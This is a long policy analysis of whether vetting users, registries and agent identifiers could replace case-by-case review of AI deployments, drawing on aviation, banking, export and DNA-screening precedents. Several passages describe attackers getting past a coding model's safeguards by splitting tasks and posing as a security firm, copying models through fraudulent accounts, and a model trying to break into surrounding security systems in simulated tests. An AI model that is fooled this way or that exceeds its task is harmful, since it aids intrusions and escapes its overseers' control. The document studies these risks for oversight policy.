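| 20,000 applicants, one check | 95 | 199 | 32% | 5 |

Staff can read 294 files carefully and ask for more evidence while the applicant waits. By contrast, an ordinary account stays in use until somebody suspends it.

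Vetting that catches 95% of malicious accounts may prevent much less than 95% of the harm. The malicious users who pass are probably those with the best documents and the most money, and they may be able to do more damage than all those who are caught. Before dropping review, a government would need to know how much harm vetting prevents.

### How hostile users have got through

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

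Today's gating would have made this harder. The model had no way to check the attackers' story, but an applicant for Red Team Access who told the same story now would have to produce evidence that the firm exists and does such work. The case therefore supports vetting users more than it counts against it. But Anthropic discovered the campaign through suspicious activity in September, when the accounts were already in use. It closed accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, too late for the organisations the group had already entered.

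Copying a model by distillation takes many more accounts, because the copier has to collect the model's answers in bulk. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

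If a check had stopped 95% of those accounts from being opened, the remaining 1,200 would each have needed about 13,000 exchanges to collect the same amount of data, which would have been much easier to notice. So an imperfect identity check can still help the people who monitor use, at least until the copiers open more accounts, as Anthropic said they did to replace the ones it banned.

Distillation also weakens gating in the long run. If the imitator releases its model as open-weight, people whom the original developer refused can download a model that has some of the same abilities but lacks the original's filters. Anthropic has responded by using classifiers to detect copying and blocking one well-known technique for new accounts. These measures may slow copying, but they can't recover answers another company has already collected.

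Some vetting failures are ordinary mistakes. In a notice that was online in late November, OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI didn't mention any misuse in the notice, but the fault shows that a trusted-user list can contain people who never properly passed the check, even if nobody tried to deceive the developer.

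### When knowing the user is enough

Vetting establishes who a customer is, while reviewing a use examines what the customer's system will do and how. For some functions, knowing who the customer is tells a reviewer almost as much as examining the use would. Very few people have a good reason to write exploits for the equipment that controls a power grid, and most of them work for grid operators, specialist testing firms or governments. If an applicant proved it was a grid operator's own testing team, a reviewer would have few questions left about its purpose.

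Anthropic still asks the most important question, which is whether each test is authorized. In-house teams that want Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic also limits Red Team and Specialized Access to the team named in the application and requires background checks and company-controlled devices. These rules make it less likely that somebody else will use the account.

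Gating does well on most of the conditions for replacing review here. The attacker needs the restricted function, and the developer can see who asks for it and refuse before any damage is done. The main doubt is whether the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which depends on how far open-weight models and other developers' models lag behind. While the lag is long, a government might reasonably stop reviewing each company's use of such a function and rely on the developer's vetting, provided somebody checks how well the vetting works.

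A developer that vets users still has to know which functions to restrict. OpenAI restricted Astra because testers had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. Vetting users can replace some review of uses only if someone keeps reviewing the models.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger from malicious users. In OpenAI's simulated tests, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing its task in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. In the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results may be right, and a utility that gives Astra access to its network needs to know about both, especially since trusted customers get the model with some of its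 filters relaxed. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment".

As with the bank's refunds, knowing who is using a general tool reveals little about how they will use it. A letting agency that uses a model to rank prospective tenants can prove its name, address and years in business, but the ranking may still put anyone with a foreign surname at the bottom. Asking the agency about its purpose wouldn't help if it didn't know the ranking was unfair, because it would truthfully answer that it was helping landlords choose tenants.

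### Customers who have customers

The letting agency would probably not have its own account with a developer, but would buy software from a company that rents the model and sells the finished tool to hundreds of agencies. The software company knows which agencies it sells to. The developer knows the software company and may see the text of each request, but it has never checked who is behind the request.

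Fraudulent resellers exploit this distance. One network described in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A developer could hardly tell from a single request whether it came from a student who wanted cheap access or from a rival laboratory.

Developers initially restrict customers from using their riskiest functions to serve others. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers resell access or build it into products for others, and Anthropic's approval at first covers only an organisation's work on its own systems. But many security firms protect other companies, so a complete ban on serving others would exclude much of the legitimate demand. TechRadar reports that OpenAI now runs a partner programme that lets some firms build its models into products they sell.

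Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product. In a "managed service", the security firm's own staff use the model and give clients only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", clients use something built on the model but can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only if they are for defensive work and have data retention switched on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model their own instructions.

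A security firm that applies to run a managed service must explain how the service works, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. This is case-by-case review, because Anthropic examines a particular system in its setting before allowing its use. Anthropic looks at the service's design because knowing the firm is no longer enough when other people will benefit from the model's work and might try to control the model.

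The review is narrow because Anthropic wants to keep hacking functions away from strangers and has no particular reason to check whether the service works well or treats people fairly. Extending the procedure to the letting agency's software would require different questions, and reviewers for a vast number of ordinary products. A less demanding option would be to make every software company vet its own customers, much as the November chip rule makes sellers ask how data centres screen their customers. Developers would then learn more about who was using their models, and some of the fraudulent resellers would have to close. But the letting agency would pass that check too, and would keep ranking its applicants as before.

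## What would shared registries add?

An official would have to know that the letting agency's ranking tool existed before examining it. Chip sales and account checks wouldn't reveal it, but a registry might. Governments, companies and researchers have set up or proposed several kinds of registry.

| What it lists | What an entry contains | Who checks it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and models | Company names, owners and contacts (New York); models above 10^25 operations (EU) | A state office; the European Commission | Mainly officials, though the EU must publish its list of models |
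| High-risk systems | Provider, purpose, status, declaration of conformity (EU) | Nobody has to before it appears | The public, with exceptions such as police systems |
| Chips and data centres | Chips imported and power used (planned in Malaysia) | Presumably the government | Presumably the government |
| Barred customers | Company names and addresses (US Entity List) | A committee of US agencies | Everyone |
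| AI agents | The agent's operator and perhaps its permissions (mostly proposals) | Whoever issues the identifier | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Incidents | What happened and which system was involved | Authorities, or a public database's editors | Officials for compulsory reports, everyone for public databases |

### The EU database

The EU database will cover the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Under the law as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 49*), a provider must register itself and its system before selling the system or putting it into service. A public authority must also register its own use. Private companies that buy the system don't have to register their use, so the database will show that a hiring tool exists but not which firms use it.

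The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the database's fields, which include the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider also attaches the declaration of conformity. No field records which model the system runs on, so if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a frontier model, officials could not reliably search the database for every hiring tool built on it.

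Providers write their own entries. The European Commission's *Article 71* puts the Commission in charge of the database and requires most of it to be public and machine-readable, but it does not tell anyone to check whether the entries are true. Journalists and competitors may catch some errors. They won't be able to do so for systems used in policing, migration and border control, because those entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The restricted entries also leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and the summaries of public bodies' impact assessments. (Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.)

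A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must still register it if it is used in one of the Annex III areas. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the Commission's proposal to drop this duty, while critics called it a possible enforcement loophole. The proposal failed, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports, but lawmakers removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries from the entry. The provider still has to name the exemption it relies on. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that authorities can ask for the provider's full written assessment. But with the summary in the database, any reader could have noticed a weak justification without an authority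 first having to think of asking for the assessment.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has no entries yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would open it only in the second half of 2027. The deadline for registering is unclear. The amending law postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in the fifth. Read literally, the law has required companies to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database doesn't exist yet. A company could reasonably argue that the rules defining a high-risk system are in a postponed section, so it has nothing to register until 2 December 2027.

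Many older systems may never appear in a registry. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market on that date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay outside the law indefinitely. Critics of the delay also expect some companies to rush risky products onto the market before the deadline.

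### New York and China

New York's RAISE Act, which takes full effect on 1 January 2027, registers companies rather than individual AI systems. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, a group of probably no more than a dozen companies. Each must file a statement of its business names, addresses, main owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and keep the statement current.

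Officials could have named most of these companies without a registry. The ownership details and contacts are more useful than the names, especially since the Act also requires the companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But the registry won't include the bank's disputes system or anything else that customers build. A developer can face penalties for failing to file, but the law doesn't require cloud companies or customers to refuse an unregistered developer's models.

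China publishes lists of algorithms and services. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion has had to file it within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The first list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In June 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a first list of 41 "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter text, images, audio or video.

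The list of generative AI services differs because it includes only services that have passed the security assessment. At the end of 2024 it had 302 services, and another 105 products built on listed models had completed the simpler local registration. A public entry gives little more than the model's name, the company, the province and the date, and officials keep the test results. But a product built on a listed model has to display that model's name and filing number, so a user who gets dangerous advice from an app can find out which model produced it. The EU database won't reliably show this.

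### When somebody has to refuse

A company can file a recommendation algorithm in China after launch, so the register mainly lists algorithms already in use. A register can block deployments if a cloud provider, an app store or a purchaser must refuse whatever is not on it. Chinese app stores have this duty for deep synthesis apps. They must check whether an app has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. In the summer of 2023, Apple removed about 100 AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a permit.

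The EU relies on public bodies to check its database before they use certain AI tools. Suppose that in early 2028 a town council wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants, but a clerk finds no entry for it in the database. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the council may not use the tool and must tell the provider or the distributor that the tool isn't registered, but it doesn't have to tell a regulator.

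The vendor then fills in the form, attaches a declaration of conformity and sends the council a link to the new entry. The council registers its own use, adds a summary of how the tool may affect people's rights, and starts ranking applicants. The refusal has done some good, because the vendor has now signed a legal declaration and the council has had to think about the effects. But no official has examined the tool, and if it marked down older applicants before, it still does. A private firm can buy the same tool without checking the database.

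Saparning proposes a stronger gate for AI deployments. A hospital or an insurer would look up a signed certificate that states what the system may do, under what conditions and until when. If an authority revoked the certificate, everyone who looked it up would see that. The certificate would also include a hash, a short code calculated from the evidence file, so that nobody could swap a test report later without detection. The hash can't show whether the report was any good. For that, the scheme relies on an authority to score the deployment before issuing the certificate, so the gate enforces case-by-case review rather than replacing it.

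### Getting onto the list, or around it

The vendor might get past the council's check by claiming that its tool only sorts CVs into folders, a narrow procedural task. It could then register the tool as exempt, and the ban on using unregistered high-risk systems would not stop the sale. The claim would be false, because the tool evaluates and ranks people, and the Act allows no exemption for systems that profile people. But the registry entry would no longer include the vendor's reasons for claiming the exemption, which might have shown that the claim was false.

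An accurate entry can also go out of date. After registering, the vendor might change the tool so that it rejects the bottom half of applicants before anyone reads their forms. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but if this one doesn't, the clerk sees the old description and has no reason to doubt it. Expiry dates, such as those on Saparning's certificates, would force the vendor to renew its entry, though perhaps only after the tool had rejected thousands of people.

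A recruiter could also use a website hosted in a country that doesn't cooperate with EU authorities. The Act covers foreign providers whose output people use in the EU, but neither the private recruiter nor its internet company has to check the register. A government could extend the duty to check the register to cloud providers, but they would have to find out what each customer was running, which would raise the same privacy objections as cloud monitoring. A foreign cloud provider might also ignore the rule.

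False entries are easier to catch when two parties report the same transaction separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of computing hardware that records each chip's chain of custody, as part of a system for pausing very large training runs. If a seller reported 1,000 chips sold and the buyer reported 800 received, officials would know which sale to investigate. They would still need the power to act on the difference. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that their system would probably collapse without both legal force and technical limits on the chips.

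The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use. Officials may then be able to check one figure against the other. Servers with 10,000 Nvidia H100s can draw about 13 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. If a data centre had imported that many chips but never drew more than 4 megawatts, the chips might be idle or somewhere else. Officials have no similar physical measure for a hiring tool, and its vendor may be the only party that knows how it works.

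### Identifiers for agents

Suppose an AI agent files 500 payment disputes with a bank in one night. The bank will want to know whose agent it is and who can stop it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, instead of only to the model. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where a system makes payments or contacts people.

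*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding proof of what the agent may do. The user gives the agent a signed digital token that names the user and sets limits. The bank can check this token much as a website checks a login. In October 2025, Visa announced a simpler arrangement for shopping, called the Trusted Agent Protocol. The agent signs its request with a secret key, and the shop verifies the signature with the matching public key from a directory.

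If banks and shops refused agents without identifiers, a directory of agents would also control access to their services. But a valid signature shows only that an agent has the key tied to its identifier. The agent might have stolen the key, or it might be the registered agent and still file 500 bad claims. An agent could also avoid the check by posing as a person on the bank's website.

Identifiers also create a privacy problem. A shop, a pharmacy and a dating site could combine their records of a person whose agent showed all three the same identifier. The issuer could create a different identifier for each site and reveal the owner only in response to a court order. That would prevent the sites from comparing records, but the issuer might know every site the agent had visited.

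### Sharing barred customers

Model developers mostly ban customers independently of one another, so a group that loses its accounts with Anthropic can try OpenAI the same day. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Developers could go further by sharing a list of barred customers.

The card industry already has a shared registry, Mastercard's MATCH. When a bank that processes card payments drops a merchant for fraud or certain other reasons, the bank must add the merchant to the list within five days. Other banks must check the list before they accept a new merchant. An entry stays for five years, and Mastercard doesn't verify its accuracy.

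Privacy campaigners would object that developers were passing suspicions about people to companies those people had never dealt with. EU law also tightly restricts private records of criminal offences. Developers could share email addresses and passport numbers as hashes, but anyone who guesses an address can calculate its hash and look for a match. A neutral body that answered developers' queries with only yes or no, and recorded who asked, would be safer.

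Shared registries could raise problems under competition law because a few developers control most access to frontier models, and a joint refusal to serve someone may be an illegal boycott. Courts have allowed some exchanges of information. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information that protected them from fraud by contractors. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006) that a shared credit register was generally lawful if the market was not highly concentrated, the register didn't identify the lenders, and every lender could join on equal terms. Because the market for frontier models is highly concentrated, developers could not rely on that ruling with much confidence. Their legal position would be stronger if they shared only facts, let each company decide for itself whom to serve,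 and opened the registry to small developers.

The most serious objection to a shared registry may be that it could list honest customers by mistake. In the invented example of 10 million accounts, a developer that closed every flagged account would shut out about 100,000 honest customers, who could still use another developer's models. If the developer also put them on a shared list, they might lose access to every frontier model.

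Developers could reduce the damage by listing a customer only after a person has reviewed the evidence. They could also give the customer reasons and access to an outside appeal, and set an expiry date for the listing. US law on credit reports offers a model. If a consumer disputes an entry, the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. Developers may reply that giving reasons would help criminals avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep detection methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding the listing, since a banned customer already knows the account has stopped working.

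### Finding a system and judging it

A registry can take over the work of finding a system and, after harm, the people responsible for it, which could save a good deal of time. Suppose that 200 employers use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects ten people a day at each of them, or 2,000 in all. Nobody notices for 300 days, and officials then need 60 days to find the vendor and all the employers and stop the tool. By then it has wrongly rejected 720,000 people. A registry that cut the search to five days would reduce the total to 610,000, or about 15% fewer. (The EU database would lead officials only to the vendor, who would have to name its private customers.)

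That is well below the 50% that review stopped in the earlier example of a harmful screening tool. An incident registry could do much better if it helped people notice the problem sooner. If people learned of the fault from reports after 100 days instead of 300, and the search again took five days, the tool would wrongly reject 210,000 people, about 71% fewer than with no registry.

But somebody has to suspect the tool before reporting it. A patient injured by a medical device usually knows that something went wrong, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline won't help here, because it applies only to frontier developers and serious safety incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases, draws heavily on news reports, so it is more likely to contain harms that journalists have already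 noticed.

Even a hundred reports from older applicants would not show whether the tool was at fault, because the employers might have received stronger applications from younger people. To find out, somebody would have to test the tool, for instance by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

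## What happened when other fields made this trade?

No country has yet replaced AI review with perimeter controls alone, so there is no direct record of how that would turn out. But governments have cut back on case-by-case decisions, or never made them, and relied on a check at some boundary instead in other fields: exports to trusted buyers, bank payments, aircraft certification and orders for synthetic DNA.

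### Vetting a data centre once

A US export licence normally covers particular goods going from one exporter to one buyer. A data centre that keeps adding chips from several suppliers could need many licences. In October 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, introduced the Data Center Validated End User programme. Officials would vet a site once, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each sale.

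The vetting was demanding. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS (2024) asked applicants to list their current and potential customers, disclose dealings with companies on US blacklists, and describe their security, their staff's access to the site and how much compute each use would need. The applicant's own government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. A committee from several departments then decided on the application and could attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the site provided to "entities or countries of concern".

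An approved data centre had to let US officials inspect it. Twice a year it had to report which chips it held, who its customers were and what they used the chips for. These requirements gave officials more continuing knowledge of a site than an ordinary licence would. BIS could also suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

BIS expected only ten applications to the data centre programme, and it apparently never announced an approval. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration split the programme in two as part of its AI Diffusion Rule and limited how many chips some approved companies could receive in each country. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 chip rule then abolished the programme. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*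 (2026) notes that pre-approval survives only for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, which are exempt from a new licence requirement if they involve only certain preapproved entities.

Nobody can say how well the data centre programme would have worked, but an older version for factories in China, which began in 2007, offers some evidence. BIS approved five companies with 14 sites between them (BIS, 2007). Those companies had accounted for 18% of licensed US exports to China the year before, so the potential saving in paperwork looked large.

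The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme a year later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the programme. GAO was more worried about inspections. The Commerce Department had called on-site reviews critical, but it had not agreed with China on how to conduct them under the programme, and its procedures for choosing and carrying them out were still in draft. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the agreement and procedures were in place. Commerce disagreed, saying that it could inspect the sites under a 2004 agreement. GAO replied that the 2004 agreement required the approved companies to obtain End-User Statements from China's Ministry of Commerce for their shipments, which was the sort of paperwork the programme was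 supposed to remove.

The programme went on for another 17 years. In September 2025 BIS removed the Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from its list (BIS 2025). It called their status a loophole and gave the companies 120 days to get ordinary licences, which it intended to grant for running existing factories. BIS expected the change to bring in about 1,000 more licence applications a year. The programme had therefore saved a good deal of work, and the government could still bring back individual review within months, but only for future shipments, because the equipment already in the factories stayed there.

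The comparison with AI is limited because the programme replaced licensing decisions about buyers and goods, not safety reviews of AI models. Chips and factory equipment also sit in buildings that officials can visit to count them. The closest thing to a review of deployments was a twice-yearly description of how customers used the computing power, which the data centre would have written itself.

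### Checking bank customers instead of payments

Officials could not judge every bank payment, and governments have never tried to. Instead, they require banks to verify their customers' identities, watch accounts for unusual activity and report anything suspicious to the authorities. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, notes that nearly every country bases its rules on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. The know-your-customer schemes proposed for cloud companies borrow heavily from this system, so its results are relevant to them.

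In the best-known estimate of those results, Pol (2020) finds in *Anti-money laundering* that the policy has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol concludes that it is reasonable to ask whether legitimate businesses are the real target.

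Pol admits the estimate is rough, calling the data "poorly validated" in his abstract and saying the findings cannot be definitive. The $3 trillion is largely guesswork because criminals don't report their profits. Interest.co.nz cites higher estimates of the share intercepted: 0.2% worldwide from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% in Europe from Europol in 2016. But even by Europol's figure, almost 99% of criminal profits get through. Pol's $3 billion would be 10% of criminal funds only if they totaled $30 billion instead of $3 trillion, and nobody thinks the total is that small.

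A better criticism is that interception is the wrong thing to measure. If a bank refuses to open an account for a fraudster who then gives up, it has prevented harm without intercepting any money. The checks may also make laundering more expensive. If they forced criminals to pay launderers an extra 5% on $3 trillion a year, criminals would lose $150 billion a year, but Pol's percentage would not change. *Uncomfortable truths?*, an article on the same problem, treats the share of criminal funds seized only as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

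If the checks deter a lot of crime, though, researchers might expect to find some trace of it. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the global system and found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the United States and other wealthy countries pushed poorer countries to adopt expensive controls but failed to implement critical parts themselves. Deterrence is hard to measure, so this doesn't prove that there is none, but it is a weak record for a system that has had more than three decades and a great deal of money.

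One problem is that dirty money looks like clean money. A bank may see a builder deposit a few thousand dollars in cash each week and have no way of telling whether he earned it from building work or from selling cocaine. Banks that face fines for failing to report suspicions also tend to report too many, as the economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011, and investigators then struggle to find the useful reports. US businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Europol found in 2017 that only about a tenth of the reports filed in the EU led to further investigation.

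Some banks have also neglected the checks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to breaking US anti-money-laundering law. The Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring for more than six years. Monitoring costs money, and the customers it catches pay the bank fees, so a bank has a reason to do it badly until it is caught.

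An AI developer has one advantage over a bank, because it can often read what the customer is asking for. A request for code to break into a power station is more obviously suspicious than a $900 transfer. But a suspicious bank can sometimes freeze the money, while a developer can't take back an answer. Banks must also check their customers by law, while developers mostly do so by choice. For ordinary uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, the developer is in much the same position as the bank with the builder.

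### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This is delegation to vetted companies rather than a perimeter control in the strict sense, because someone still examines each design. The boundary check is the FAA's decision about which companies to trust with that work. The case is relevant because a government that relied on perimeter controls would probably also rely on trusted AI developers to keep testing their own models.

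The arrangement saves the government a lot of money. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The safety record had also been excellent, with one accidental passenger death on US passenger airlines from early 2009 through 2018. Manufacturers' engineers often know more about a new system than the FAA's staff, which is a good reason to involve them.

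Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved a tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA engineers responsible for certifying the design did not fully understand this change.

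In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Several official investigations criticised the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had too few specialists for the job, with an office of roughly 45 people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

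The House transportation committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

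Keeping more of the work inside the FAA might not have been enough, because reviewers who depend on a company for their facts can make the same mistakes as the company. The FAA itself decided what the pilots' training should cover, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because Boeing employees had misled it about how the software worked.

The FAA was also slow to use its power to stop flights. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It did not ground the MAX until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries.

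The government then took back some of the work. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months while it examined the redesign. In 2020 Congress barred the agency from delegating decisions on critical design features until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. From late 2019 the FAA also inspected every new MAX itself before delivery, until September 2025, when it let Boeing resume the job on alternate weeks. Those inspections can find a badly fitted part, but they would not have found the problem with MCAS, because the software on the aircraft that crashed worked as Boeing had designed it.

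Like aircraft manufacturers, AI developers know much more about their products than any regulator and are in a hurry. Most differences between the two industries make delegation riskier for AI. Aviation has detailed standards that took decades to develop, and a manufacturer brings out a new aircraft model every few years rather than every few weeks. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one type in a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

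### Screening orders for DNA

Somebody who gets dangerous advice about a virus from an AI model still needs biological material to act on it, and companies that make DNA to order are one place to stop them. Governments don't generally license each order, but many of the companies screen orders themselves. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If they find a worrying match, a specialist asks what the customer wants the DNA for and can refuse the order.

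The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, says that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity and that they all screen orders. Honest laboratories mostly choose a supplier on price and delivery time, so about 80% of their orders may well go through a member. But a person with bad intentions would look for a company outside the consortium, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how likely screening is to stop them.

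At the start of 2026, few laws required screening. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, starting in April 2025, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for US companies.

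There is no count of attacks that screening has prevented, so the evidence comes from tests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered lightly disguised fragments of a past pandemic virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Industry representatives objected that the order came from a legitimate biosecurity organisation and that the fragments were legal to sell. That is a fair defence of how the companies judged the customer, but it is less reassuring about how they screened the sequences.

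DNA screening has gaps because not all companies screen, each sees only its own orders, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. AI is creating another gap. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of toxins that screening software often failed to recognise. After the software makers updated their tools, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers ran this test on computers and made none of the toxins.

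The result matters if DNA screening is meant to make up for weaker review of AI models, because the two safeguards are not independent. A more capable model may both give better advice and help its user get past the screening. Somebody would have to keep examining the models to know when the screening software needed another update.

DNA screening still checks for danger more directly than most controls on AI do. The company selling the DNA can compare the ordered sequence with a list and hold the order before shipping it. There is no comparable list of harmful refund decisions or unfair rankings. Screening also helps only with harms that require someone to order DNA, which are a small part of what people worry about with AI.

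### Why some checks worked better

None of these cases is a clear success, but they failed in different ways. DNA screening has the best basis because it examines the thing that could do the damage. It can catch a dangerous order from a respectable university, which an identity check would let through. Banks mainly check the customer and the pattern of payments, and both can seem normal when the money comes from crime. An AI developer's filter resembles DNA screening when it blocks requests for working exploits, but a developer that only verifies a company's name and address is doing what a bank does and should probably expect similar results.

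Boeing's engineers had the design, the test results and the expertise to see that MCAS was dangerous. Some of them were acting for the FAA and could in principle have withheld approval, but Boeing paid their salaries and wanted to deliver the aircraft on time. TD Bank and the DNA companies have a milder conflict of interest, since they lose business when they refuse a customer. BIS had no sales to lose when it took Samsung off its list. Developers that sell access to their models, like the bank, lose business when they refuse customers, so a government that relied on their refusals would need a way to find out when they should have refused and didn't.

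BIS could also bring individual review back fairly easily because it had never stopped issuing licences. It already had the forms, the legal powers and the staff, although it now had about 1,000 more applications to deal with. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX but had let Boeing do so much of the certification work that it first had to learn how MCAS behaved. A government that closed its AI testing unit would be worse off than the FAA because it would need new staff and might need a new law, and the deployments that caused the alarm would continue in the meantime. The FAA's delay after the Lion Air crash also suggests that a government should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to resume individual review, because officials who are waiting for a company's fix can easily wait too long.

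## Which harms do perimeter controls not reach?

Controls on computing power and model access have gaps, just as screening DNA orders can't stop an attack that needs no DNA. They mostly miss harm caused by customers who pass every check, by people who run a downloaded model, by people who make a finished model more capable, and by a developer's own systems before anyone else can use them. Case-by-case review also misses some of this harm, so not all of it is a reason to keep review.

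### A lawful tool in a lawful business

An employer needs very little computing power to sort job applications. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a CV of 2,000 tokens takes about 3.2×10^13 operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity could process about 12 CVs a second, or about a million a day. The US remote-access rule starts to matter at 758 of these chips, and only if the customers come from restricted countries.

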